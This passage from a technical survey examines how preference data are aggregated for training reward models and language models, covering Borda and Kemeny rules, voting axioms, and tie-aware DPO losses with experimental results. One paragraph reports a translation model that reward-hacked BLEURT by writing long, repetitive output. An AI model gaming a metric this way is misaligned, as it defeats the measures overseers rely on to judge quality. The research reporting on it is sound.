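Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that this always happens under certain conditions. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this means that the wins the model predicts for a response add up to the wins it actually has:

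$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \text{ beats } z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r_y - r_z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn opponent. Red has 0.4 wins per comparison with blue and 1 per comparison with green, and the model predicts 0.576 and 0.824, which also add up to 1.4. The right-hand side grows with $r_y$, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

The proof is for a single prompt and assumes that each response's score can be adjusted freely. It also assumes unlimited data, that both responses in each comparison are drawn from the same distribution, and that the loss has a finite minimum. The last condition rules out, for example, a response that wins every comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves the same result for DPO, which replaces the score with the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities.

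Because the opponent $z$ is random, the order depends on which responses the developer samples. If red and blue are equally common in the sample, red comes first when green makes up more than 20% of it, and blue comes first when green makes up less. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has an example in which raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's order of the other two. More data doesn't help, since the result already assumes an unlimited amount. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so green's share can easily grow by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

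Red could be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. The Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable, and critics object that this rewards blandness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the majority should prevail and propose training towards a maximal lottery, a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Here the maximal lottery gives blue all the probability, but when majorities form a cycle, it spreads the probability over several responses.

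Halpern and colleagues extend the Borda result to ties by counting each tie as half a win, which is equivalent to the half label. This can change the winner. Suppose the three people who put blue first see no difference between red and green, and chose red only because the interface required a choice. With a tie option, red drops to 5.5 points and green rises to 3.5, so blue wins with 6. The forced choice between red and green had kept blue from winning. Kemeny's rule puts blue first in both cases, and with the ties recorded it returns "blue | red, green", with red and green tied.

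Taking a majority vote on each pair before training, as many developers do, is a simpler way to rank blue first. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two, red wins one and green wins none. When every pair has a strict majority and the majorities don't form a cycle, Kemeny's rule gives the same order as Copeland's. Kemeny's rule can therefore give a different ranking from majority labels only when there are cycles or ties.

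### What training guarantees when scores depend on features

A real reward model can't adjust each response's score independently, because it computes all the scores with the same parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version of this restriction. Each response has a known list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each voter ranks all the responses using her own weights. The aggregation rule must return a ranking that a single set of weights can produce. This resembles training only the last layer of a reward model on top of a fixed language model.

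Some rankings are then impossible. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no weight puts the middle one first. Ge and colleagues ask which axioms, the standard requirements of voting theory, a rule can still meet. They propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which never contradicts a unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each position it chooses the response with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights allows there.

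| Axiom | Requirement | Bradley–Terry | Linear Kemeny | Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | If every voter prefers A to B, A ranks higher | fails | fails | holds |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority choices form a ranking that some weights can produce, the rule returns it | fails | holds | holds |
| Majority consistency | A response that most voters rank first comes first | fails | fails | holds |
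| Winner monotonicity | Moving the winner up on a ballot never makes it lose | not examined | not examined | holds |
| Separability | If two groups each produce the same ranking, so do the groups combined | not examined | holds | fails |

The colour example shows that Bradley–Terry training fails majority consistency. It also fails Pareto optimality, which is more surprising because the Borda count satisfies that axiom. The proof uses three responses, A, B and C, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and a near-copy of each. The near-copies A′, B′ and C′ can have, for example, features (1.9, 1), (0.9, 1) and (−0.1, 0.05).

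Suppose 60% of voters weight the two features 1 and 4, and the other 40% weight them −1 and 0. Both groups score C′ at 0.1 and C at 0, so everyone prefers C′. But Bradley–Terry training must fit all 15 pairs with two weights, and most of those pairs compare A or B with something else. The best fit has weights of about 0.22 and 0.09, which put C′ 0.018 below C. This fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because it doesn't return the ranking that 60% of voters share, even though some weights can produce it.

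Ge and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with a wide class of convex losses, including the exponential and hinge losses. Basing the loss on majority choices restores pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that every rule that uses only majority choices fails Pareto optimality in this setting. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are in practice. The reversed margin in the example above is also tiny.

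### Linear Kemeny

The linear Kemeny rule considers only the rankings that some weights can produce and chooses the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency because a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair has the fewest possible disagreements. It satisfies separability because the disagreements of two groups add up.

An example with six voters, 20 responses and seven weights shows that linear Kemeny is not Pareto optimal. In the example, the voters' majority ranking requires $w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_7 > w_1$, which is impossible, so at least one of the seven inequalities must fail. Reversing the first affects one pair of responses, on which all six voters agree. Reversing any other affects three pairs, on which five voters agree and one dissents. The majority ranking already has 18 disagreements with the voters. Reversing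 the first inequality raises the total to 24, and reversing one of the others raises it to 30. Linear Kemeny therefore contradicts all six voters on one pair, which includes the response they all rank first.

One can require the rule to respect unanimous preferences, but Ge and colleagues show that it then loses separability. The table of axioms in *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lists linear Kemeny as Pareto optimal. Kemeny's rule is Pareto optimal when every ranking is available, but the six-voter example shows that it is not when rewards must be linear.

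### Letting the voters tie

In Ge and colleagues' model, voters can't submit ties, because each voter's weights are assumed to give every response a different score. The resulting ranking must also be strict. If only the ballots could contain ties, a Kemeny rule would ignore them, because a tie adds 1 to the Kemeny distance whichever response ranks first. The result would be the same as if the developer had dropped the ties from the data.

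The resulting ranking must also be able to contain ties, so the rule needs a penalty for them. The printed formula for linear Kemeny counts only pairs that the reward function puts in the wrong order, so a reward function that scored every response equally would incur no penalty. This is the problem with a tie penalty of zero, and Ge and colleagues avoid it by requiring strict rankings.

An and colleagues turn Kemeny's rule into a loss for ordinary gradient-based training, and their version has the same blind spot. For a label that prefers A, the loss at margin $m$ is $\sigma(-m)$, up to a scale factor. This is a smooth step from 1, when the model has the pair badly wrong, to 0, when it has it clearly right. A half label averages the losses for the two possible winners, but

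$$\tfrac12\sigma(-m)+\tfrac12\sigma(m) = \tfrac12$$

at every margin. The half label that pulls margins towards zero in Bradley–Terry training has no effect at all here. An and colleagues use two-way labels and synthetic data, so their experiments don't run into this.

A Kemeny loss for ties needs two steps. Say that the model ties two responses when their margin is smaller than a threshold $h$. The two statements behind Kemeny's distance, "A is at least as good as B" and "B is at least as good as A", now correspond to $m > -h$ and $m < h$. Each gets its own smooth step:

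$$L_{\text{A}} = \sigma(h-m)+\sigma(-h-m), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = \sigma(m-h)+\sigma(-m-h),$$

and the loss for a label of B is $\sigma(m-h)+\sigma(m+h)$. If the steps are sharp, a label for A costs 0 when the model puts A clearly ahead, 1 when the model ties the pair and 2 when it puts B clearly ahead. These are Kemeny's penalties, so the loss follows the one-pair rule and ties the responses in the earlier example with 40 labels for A, 10 for B and 50 ties. Since the ties come from a threshold, they don't have to be transitive.

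Even then, Pareto optimality can still fail, because ballots without ties are allowed. A threshold makes some of these failures milder. C′ and C were only 0.018 apart, so almost any threshold would leave them tied instead of reversed.

Both Kemeny losses are harder to train with than the Bradley–Terry loss. Their slope is close to zero far from the steps, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong receives almost no correction. At a margin of −5 with a label for A, the slope has magnitude 0.993 under Bradley–Terry and 0.007 under the one-step Kemeny loss. The small slope protects the model from a few mistaken labels, but it can also leave real errors uncorrected.

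### Two assumptions about error

Kemeny's rule can also be read as a statistical estimate. H. Peyton Young drew attention to this in a 1988 article on Condorcet's theory of voting. Suppose there is one correct strict ranking, and every label gets its pair wrong with the same probability $e$, below one half, independently of the others. If a candidate ranking agrees with $G$ labels and disagrees with $D$, the probability of the data under it is

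$$(1-e)^G e^D.$$

The total $G+D$ is fixed, so each extra disagreement multiplies the probability by $e/(1-e)$, which is less than 1. The most probable ranking is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking.

The Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that errors become rarer as the margin grows. The weaker response wins 27% of comparisons at a margin of 1 but only 0.7% at a margin of 5. The loss on a label that contradicts the scores exceeds the loss on one that agrees with them by exactly the margin, since $\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m) = m$. Kemeny's rule gives every contradiction the same penalty. This difference explains the colour example. In Bradley–Terry training, red's unanimous wins over green raise red's score, which also helps red in the comparison with blue. Under Kemeny's rule, those wins do not directly affect how red compares with blue.

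The Bradley–Terry assumption is more believable if annotators are trying to measure the quality of a response, because people mix up two nearly equal answers more often than a good one and a terrible one. But Ge and colleagues point out that people with different values may disagree without anyone being wrong, and neither likelihood describes that kind of disagreement, so they compare rules by axioms.

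The choice between the rules doesn't always change the ranking. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares five language models using 15,000 rankings, and the Kemeny consensus puts them in the same order as the Bradley–Terry scores. The scores also measure the gaps between models. The second and third models are 0.09 apart and the fourth and fifth are 0.36 apart, but in the consensus both pairs are one place apart.

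When ties are allowed, Kemeny's rule and maximum likelihood can give different results. Suppose each unit of Kemeny distance between a label and the truth halves the label's probability. If A is truly better, 57% of labels favour A, 29% are ties and 14% favour B. If the two are truly equal, the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%. When more labels favour A than B, maximum likelihood puts A first once about 40% of all labels favour A, whereas Kemeny's rule requires more than half. They differ because a true tie has two neighbouring wrong answers and a true win for A has only one, so the probabilities add up to different totals before scaling. A developer who wants to justify Kemeny's treatment of ties therefore has to use the conditions on the distance rather than Young's argument.

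### What preference data would need

Unlike an election, which has a fixed list of candidates, a language model has no fixed list of responses. Dai and Fleisig (2024) also note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that voting theory often assumes every voter ranks every candidate, whereas each annotator sees only a small share of the responses and only a few annotators see any given one.

If a pair has only one label, the Kemeny consensus is that label. Collecting several labels per pair gives the rule something to aggregate and makes the result more reliable. If annotators err independently 30% of the time, the majority of five errs 16% of the time. But the same budget would pay for single labels on five different pairs, and ordinary training already pools evidence across similar pairs through the model's shared parameters. Repeated labels are a better use of the budget where the developer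 suspects real disagreement.

To get rankings that a consensus rule can combine, the developer would need to sample a short list of responses for each prompt and have several annotators each rank the whole list, with ties allowed. Collecting several labels for each pair isn't enough if the pairs don't overlap. InstructGPT's annotators ranked lists of four to nine responses, but this design also requires several people to rank each list. A list of seven covers 21 pairs, and if everyone ranks all seven, the developer doesn't have to decide how to treat missing judgements.

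However much labelling is done, a reward model has to score responses to new prompts that nobody has ranked, whereas an election only has to rank its own candidates. The consensus can therefore serve only as training data for a model that generalises, and the linear examples show that such a model can break guarantees that hold for the consensus itself. The developer would have to test for this on prompts held out from training. Dai and Fleisig suggest a version of unanimity suited to such a test: if every voter scores one response above another by more than some amount $\varepsilon$, the reward model should too, even for unseen responses. The test ignores smaller differences, which leaves room for ties.

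A consensus also loses the strength of preferences. It records A ahead of B whether 51% or 100% of annotators agreed. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the rewards. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It uses a language model to compare several responses to the same prompt, repeats each comparison and takes the majority verdict. It repairs cycles in the verdicts by settling the pairs with the largest vote differences first, which is a fast approximation to Kemeny's rule. The reward of a response is the number of others it beats, times a constant.

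Compared with rewards taken from the judge's stated probabilities, this method raised the trained model's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, and from 8.0% to 11.2% on ArenaHardV2, a harder one. These gains are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the Kemeny step contributed. In a strict ranking, the number of wins can't reflect how far apart two responses are in quality, although Wang and colleagues say it does. The best of four responses beats three others, the next beats two, and so on, so neighbours always differ by one win. Because the judge can't call a tie, two equally good neighbours get the same gap as a good one and a bad one.

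The remedy is to keep the vote counts. If four of five annotators prefer A, a label of 0.8 gives a best margin of 1.39, while a consensus label of 1 gives no finite best margin. A developer could keep such labels for most pairs and use Kemeny's rule only to decide which pairs count as ties. For the group with 40 votes for A, 10 for B and 50 ties, however, Kemeny's rule would replace the half-label average of 0.65 with 0.5, reducing the best margin from 0.62 to 0, although A's supporters outnumber B's four to one. This makes sense if the reward should favour a response only when a majority prefers it, but it discards useful evidence if the reward should reflect which way people lean.

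### Computing the consensus

Finding a Kemeny consensus is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every long list, and none exists unless P equals NP. For short lists, a computer can simply try every ranking:

| Responses | Pairs | Rankings with ties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 75 |
| 5 | 10 | 541 |
| 6 | 15 | 4,683 |
| 7 | 21 | 47,293 |
| 8 | 28 | 545,835 |
| 9 | 36 | 7,087,261 |

Once the program has computed the combined input matrix, evaluating a ranking takes at most one addition per pair of responses. For nine responses, evaluating all possible rankings, including those with ties, takes at most about 255 million additions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

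Longer lists need a better search, so Romano and colleagues developed BOLT, which starts from several plausible rankings, moves one item at a time, and then finds the best way to divide the resulting order into tied groups. BOLT doesn't guarantee the best ranking, so they checked it against exact solutions. It found the best ranking on all 60 small problems with four to seven items and no restrictions on the groups. On a benchmark of 83 larger problems, it found the best ranking 72 times and came very close on the rest, taking at most 12.7 seconds.

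Disagreement between judges makes the search harder. In simulations with 50 items and fairly similar judges, BOLT found the best ranking 99% of the time. With 100 items and judges who ranked almost at random, it found the best ranking 7% of the time, although many other rankings were nearly as good in that case. Exact methods also slow down. The exact solver took 37 minutes on one list of 351 items, while BOLT came within 22 units of the smallest total distance in less than a second.

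These results apply to one list at a time, which is enough to produce consensus labels for separate prompts. Linear Kemeny instead requires the same weights to fit every list at once. The only exact algorithm that Ge and colleagues describe checks, for every ranking, whether some weights can produce it. This is impractical with thousands of prompts, so the practical options are to use a smooth loss such as the one in *Differential Voting*, or to compute a separate consensus for each short list and then train on the labels as usual.

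## Experiments that add tied pairs to training

A developer who drops tied pairs discards some data but needs no new labels or loss function. Training one model with those pairs and another without them directly tests whether they are worth keeping.

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of this kind. They used DPO, so the margins came from the language model itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate Chinese and French into English, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts.

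### Ties built from the closest scores

Chen and colleagues identified tied pairs using automatic scores rather than annotators' judgments. For each text, they sampled eight responses, scored them and took the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They scored translations with BLEURT, a program that rates a translation by comparing it with a human one, and summaries with a model already trained with DPO on the same data.

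They then compared four ways of training:

- plain DPO on the clear pairs only;
- plain DPO on clear and tied pairs, with one response in each tied pair recorded as the winner;
- DPO with the Rao–Kupper loss on clear and tied pairs;
- DPO with the Davidson loss on clear and tied pairs.

The experiments ran each method at many values of $\beta$, because a model can often improve in quality by moving further from the starting model. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for an unchanged model and grows as the trained model favours outputs that were unlikely under the starting model. A method is better if it reaches the same quality at a smaller divergence.

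For Chinese, the best results were as follows. The table leaves out one run of plain DPO that scored higher by producing bad translations.

| Training | Best BLEURT score | Smallest divergence at that score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.6 | 0 |
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| Plain DPO, ties given a winner | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| Rao–Kupper | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Davidson | 67.1 | 13.3 |

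Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO's training data lowered the score by half a point. The two tie-aware losses recovered that half point with less than half the divergence that plain DPO needed on clear pairs. Results were similar on COMET, another translation metric, which was not used to build these pairs. The best COMET scores were 81.3 for clear pairs only, 80.6 when tied pairs labeled with a winner were added, and 81.1 for each tie-aware loss.

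The claim about divergence is weaker than the table suggests. Plain DPO on clear pairs was never run at a $\beta$ high enough to bring its divergence below 29, and its score had not started to fall by then, so it might have kept 67.1 at a smaller divergence too. The advantage disappeared in the French runs, which reached lower divergences. Plain DPO on clear pairs scored 76.5 at a divergence of 10.7, and the Davidson loss scored 76.6 at 10.3.

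Each setting also had only one run. Divergence should fall as $\beta$ rises, but in the Davidson runs on the Chinese data it was 17.0 at $\beta = 0.4$, 26.9 at 0.6 and 15.0 at 0.7. With that much noise, a half-point difference in BLEURT between two single runs would be weak evidence that one method is better.

The summaries give better evidence because all four methods ran at small divergences. Another reward model, PairRM, compared the summaries with 256 human-written ones. The table shows how often PairRM ranked the model's summary above the human-written one, with the divergence in brackets.

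| Training | Smaller divergence | Larger divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 59.0% (5.8) | 63.7% (10.0) |
| Plain DPO, ties given a winner | 57.8% (7.6) | 57.4% (17.2) |
| Rao–Kupper | 65.6% (6.2) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson | 64.8% (6.8) | 67.2% (9.9) |

At a divergence of about 6, the Rao–Kupper loss beat plain DPO on clear pairs by 17 summaries out of 256. Each percentage has a sampling error of about 3 points, so one comparison could be luck, but the tie-aware losses also led at a divergence of about 10. Plain DPO did as well when it could drift much further from the starting model. Its best run reached 71.5% at a divergence of 57, and the Davidson loss reached the same score at 54. So the tie-aware losses improved results here for a developer who wants to stay close to the starting model, but they did not raise the best achievable score.

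### Why ties keep the model close to its start

Chen and colleagues explain the smaller divergence with a formula for the policy that DPO would find if it could fit each pair perfectly. For two responses A and B,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 60% of judgements favour A and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is $1.5^{10}$, and training should multiply the odds of A over B by about 58. If the judgements split evenly, as in a tied pair, the factor is 1, and training should leave the odds unchanged.

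Even plain DPO shows the effect, because the recorded winners of near-identical pairs are close to arbitrary and their effects partly cancel out over a large dataset. On the Chinese data at $\beta = 0.5$, adding ties with a recorded winner cut the divergence from 51.0 to 15.5 and lowered the BLEURT score only from 66.5 to 66.4. The earlier table shows a half-point loss because plain DPO on clear pairs improved at higher values of $\beta$, while plain DPO with ties did not.

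Keeping the model close to its starting point can be valuable. In the run omitted from the Chinese table, plain DPO on clear pairs at $\beta = 0.1$ reached the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the reference. Its COMET score was 70.2, well below the untrained model's 77.9. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking because the model had learned to write long, repetitive text that BLEURT did not penalize. They note that either a larger $\beta$ or tied pairs with a tie-aware loss can prevent it.

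But the French results show that tied pairs do not guarantee a better model. At $\beta = 1.2$, plain DPO on clear pairs and the Rao–Kupper loss with ties produced models that look about equally good on divergence (11.8 for both) and BLEURT (76.5 and 76.3). However, the DPO model's translations were about as long as the references, while the Rao–Kupper model's were 57% longer. The Rao–Kupper model also scored only 24.4 on BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words and phrases, against 38.8 for the DPO model.

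### Recognising a tie

A tie-aware loss should also help the model tell ties from clear preferences. Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,980 tied and 3,980 clear pairs of Chinese translations that they had held out of training. They fed each model's margins into the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas and used the resulting probabilities to classify each pair. At $\beta = 0.1$ the results were:

| Training | Rao–Kupper rule, all pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Davidson rule, all pairs |
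|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% | 65.3% |
| Plain DPO, ties given a winner | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% | 71.0% |
| Rao–Kupper | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% | not tested |
| Davidson | not tested | not tested | not tested | 73.8% |

Adding tied pairs to the data, even with arbitrary winners, accounted for more than half of the improvement from 60.1% to 73.1%. The proper loss added the remaining 6.1 points, though part of that gain may come from the choice of rule. If a rule picks the most probable outcome, the Rao–Kupper formula with $\theta = 3$ predicts a tie when the margin is below $\log(7/3)$, or 0.85, and the Davidson formula with $\nu = 1$ predicts one when it is below $2\log 2$, or 1.39. Plain DPO does better with the wider Davidson band, which shrinks its deficit to 2.8 points.

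For the model trained without ties, no cut-off on the margin would reliably separate tied pairs from clear ones. Its margins averaged 8.2 on clear pairs, with a standard deviation of 12.0, and 0.7 on tied pairs, with a standard deviation of 13.2. The average for ties is close to zero only because the winner is arbitrary, so large positive margins offset large negative ones. On most tied pairs, the model gave one response a probability close to 1 of being better. Training on ties that had been assigned a winner reduced the standard deviation on tied pairs to 4.8. The Rao–Kupper loss reduced it to 1.3 and the Davidson loss to 2.0. Margins are half as large with half labels, so the Davidson figure is equivalent to 1.0 on that scale.

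These figures matter because reward models' margins drive later training. A reward model with a strong but arbitrary preference between equally good responses would push a language model towards one of them for no reason. However, accuracy on the clear pairs fell from 87.1% to 74.5%.

### The missing half-label control

The comparison between plain DPO and the tie-aware losses varies both the probability model and the labels on tied pairs. Plain DPO had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner, whereas the tie-aware losses used the tie labels. If the tie-aware losses do better, the reason could be either the third outcome in their probability model or the absence of false winner labels. Training plain DPO with a label of one half for each tie would separate these explanations.

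Chen and colleagues do not list half-label DPO among the systems they compare. But they set $\nu$ to 1, so their Davidson runs have the same solutions as half-label DPO at half the $\beta$. The training steps should also be nearly the same, because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor of 2. RMSProp, the optimiser in these experiments, removes such a factor by dividing each gradient by its typical size. The Davidson rows in the tables can therefore be read as results for half-label DPO.

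On this reading, half labels recover the quality lost by assigning arbitrary winners to tied pairs. The Rao–Kupper loss, the only loss here that treats ties in a substantially different way, has no visible advantage over half labels. At a divergence of about 12.5 on the summaries, the Rao–Kupper model won 174 of the 256 comparisons and the Davidson model won 173.

The difference in $\beta$ doesn't explain the gap to plain DPO either. The Davidson run at $\beta = 0.3$, which corresponds to half labels at $\beta = 0.15$, won 68.8% of comparisons. Plain DPO with a winner for each tie won 57.4% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 58.6% at $\beta = 0.3$, so it would probably have won far less than 68.8% at $\beta = 0.15$.

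In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair of the summary data and trained plain DPO again. The model won 156 comparisons instead of 150, a difference well within the noise, so the recorded winners meant little. Training on both versions at once would have given every tied pair a half label. In theory, arbitrary winners and half labels should lead to the same result with unlimited data, so the ten-point gap between them here measures how much noise the arbitrary winners add when the data are limited and the model sees each pair once.

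The missing control matters more for losses of the Rao–Kupper type, because a gain over plain DPO that has to pick winners in tied pairs can't show that the extra parameter $\theta$ was worth adding. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* trains on tied pairs with random labels or with labels in both directions (which amount to half labels), but its purpose is to make models rely less on spurious features.

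### Ties from disagreeing metrics and from correct answers

The final version of the paper, published at NeurIPS 2025, adds two experiments with other kinds of tie. In one, on Chinese translation, Chen and colleagues counted a pair as tied if metrics ranked its two translations differently. Both tie-aware losses beat plain DPO on every metric, based on each method's best result over five values of $\beta$.

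In this kind of tie, the metrics disagree, and one may strongly favour the first translation while another strongly favours the second. A margin near zero is a sensible compromise if the metrics are imperfect measures of one underlying quality, since neither deserves full trust when they conflict. It would be less sensible if one metric measured accuracy and another fluency and readers cared about only one. The baseline also trained only on the clear pairs, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the additional data.

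The other experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 70.9% of the test problems. Chen and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each training problem, and when all eight were correct, they used two of them, chosen at random, as a tied pair. The tie-aware losses gave better results than plain DPO, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the models keeping more of the correct answers they already had.

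That explanation fits the formula above. A problem that the model always solves has no wrong solution to serve as the loser, so a dataset of clear preferences leaves it out. Training on the other problems may then make the model's answers to this one worse. A tied pair of correct solutions brings the easy problem back into the data and trains the model to keep its odds between them unchanged, which helps preserve existing skills. The tie means only that both solutions reach the right number, and they may still differ a good deal in clarity or length. It would be useful to test whether a stronger penalty for drifting, applied only to the easy problems, would have the same effect.

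### Ties labelled by language models and ties already in the data

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* used open-source language models to mark some pairs as ties in a conventional preference dataset, where every pair originally had a winner. Fine-tuning with the Rao–Kupper model consistently beat fine-tuning with Bradley–Terry on the new labels. These labels come closer to an annotator's judgement than ties based on a difference in scores, because a language model that reads both responses can take into account things the scores don't capture, but they are still only estimates of what people would say.

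The paper's examples show why it matters who decides that a pair is tied. They come from a well-known dataset of human preferences, and ten separate reward models gave each example pair an average margin close to zero. In one, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. Most people would accept that as a tie. In another, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists several themes, and the other drifts into remarks about wanting our children to have a good life. The average margin was 0.0, with a standard deviation of 0.36 across the ten models. Few readers would call these answers equal, so a rule that turned small margins into ties would have mislabelled the pair.

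Guo and colleagues used ties already present in their data instead of collecting new labels. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B and found that TODO, their Rao–Kupper variant of DPO, predicted preferences better than plain DPO, both on data like the training set and on other data. TODO also did well on datasets without ties. When there are no ties, a Rao–Kupper loss is a Bradley–Terry loss with a fixed margin between winner and loser, so the improvement must come from that margin. When ties are present, the loss still includes the margin, which may account for some of the gain.

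*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, which argues for half labels on theoretical grounds, reports experiments that better isolate the effect of the labels. It keeps the usual cross-entropy loss and varies how finely the labels divide the range from 0 to 1. Finer labels gave better reward models, again on familiar and unfamiliar data, and including a certain proportion of tied pairs in the training set improved learning. The proportion has to be moderate, since a model that gives every response the same score would perfectly fit a dataset made up entirely of ties. Because the loss stays the same, these results can't come from a third outcome or a fixed lead, so they support the half label itself.

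### Ranked lists with ties

Pairs are a poor format for a prompt with many sampled responses. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and treating the pairs separately ignores that they come from one ranking. Some methods train on the whole ranking instead, usually with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, with the best response chosen from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. These methods normally need a strict order, without ties.

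That is a problem when the ranking comes from an answer checker. If six of eight solutions are correct and two are wrong, only 12 of the 28 pairs have a real winner. A strict list has to put the other 16 in some arbitrary order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, offer a method called GraphDPO that takes a ranking with ties. Each response competes only against those in lower groups. If $s_i$ is the DPO score of response $i$ and $W_i$ is the set of responses ranked below it, its loss is

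$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{k\in W_i}e^{s_k}},$$

and responses in the lowest group have no loss of their own.

When A and B tie above C (written "A, B | C") and all three have equal scores, GraphDPO pushes A and B up with strength 0.5 each and pushes C down with strength 1. If training uses the strict list A | B | C instead, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes A up with strength 0.667 and B with only 0.167, so it starts to separate two responses that tied. In experiments on GSM8K, a second set of mathematics problems and a set of programming tasks, GraphDPO consistently did better than plain DPO and methods that train on lists.

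The ties may not account for the whole gain, because GraphDPO can also place a verified solution at the top of each ranking. The best control would be a version of GraphDPO that breaks ties at random but is otherwise unchanged.

Unlike the other methods in these experiments, GraphDPO also has no term that compares two tied responses. This amounts to dropping the tied pairs while keeping each response's comparisons with the rest of the ranking. If A and B are tied but A's score is higher, nothing directly pulls their scores together, although B gets a stronger push away from the lower-ranked C and may catch up. GraphDPO treats responses that cannot be compared in the same way, such as two programs that pass the same number of tests but not the same tests. For those, having no comparison is arguably better than a half label, which would imply a margin of zero.

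GraphDPO differs most from Chen and colleagues' approach when all eight solutions are correct. GraphDPO then has no lower group, so the preference loss is zero and the model learns no preference between responses from that prompt. Chen and colleagues took their ties from such prompts and attribute their gain in mathematics to these prompts. The two results are compatible, because GraphDPO has a separate penalty for drifting from the starting model and may not need ties to limit drift.

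### No direct test of Kemeny labels

GraphDPO takes rankings with ties as input, the same kind of ranking that Kemeny's rule produces, but each ranking came from a single source, so there was nothing to aggregate. No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on Kemeny consensus labels from several annotators, with or without ties. The closest method, by Wang and colleagues, removes cycles from one language model's repeated verdicts and returns a ranking without ties.

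A direct test would need several annotators to rank the same lists with ties allowed, and at least three reward models trained on those rankings. One would learn from the average of the half labels, one from the majority of the strict votes on each pair, and one from the Kemeny consensus. The labels for the last two would differ only where the number of ties equals or exceeds one side's lead, or where the pairwise majorities or ties can't all fit into one ranking. For example, if two of five annotators prefer A, one prefers B and two call a tie, A has the majority of strict votes, but Kemeny's rule ties the pair. A researcher could count such pairs before training, and if they were rare, the choice between these two rules could hardly matter.

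Liu, Sun and colleagues mention an extension that would suit such data, but leave it for future work. Each comparison in the graph could have a weight between 0 and 1, so that uncertain comparisons count for less. The weights could record how many annotators agreed, which a plain consensus ranking discards.

### How far score-built ties resemble human ones

Taking the closest two of eight responses produces unusually close pairs. If the eight scores fall at random on a scale from 0 to 63, the closest two will be about 1 point apart on average, while two picked at random will be about 21 points apart. People call ties over a much wider range of differences, and the pairs they find hard to judge are those in the middle, with a small but real difference. An accuracy of 73% on very close pairs and clear ones is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the hard pairs.

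Ties built from scores work well for testing the mathematics of a loss because the researcher knows that the two responses are nearly equal by the chosen measure. The correct margin is therefore close to zero, and any large margin is an error. The experiments show that picking a winner arbitrarily causes these errors and that half labels or a tie-aware loss largely remove them.

Human ties are less uniform, and people label some pairs as tied for reasons other than equal quality. If many human ties are like this, pulling every tied margin towards zero could hide real differences in quality, and dropping the tied pairs might be better. Chen and colleagues suggest testing human-annotated ties next, and note that annotation guidelines usually tell people to pick a winner.

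## Experiments that use ties to suppress irrelevant features

If two answers are equally good but one is twice as long, a model that scores them differently must be relying on length or something correlated with it. Training on tied pairs can therefore correct a model that prefers responses for the wrong reasons. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. Their method, tie training, adds pairs of equal quality to the ordinary preference data and picks each winner at random, so the label averages one half. The DPO loss stays the same.

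### How a model learns a spurious feature

In a simple example, a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features, accuracy and length. Only accuracy makes a response better, so it is a core feature and length is a spurious one. The training data contain 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in each feature. In 80 comparisons, the more accurate response is also longer, and annotators choose it 72 times. In the other 20, the more accurate response is shorter, and annotators choose it 14 times.

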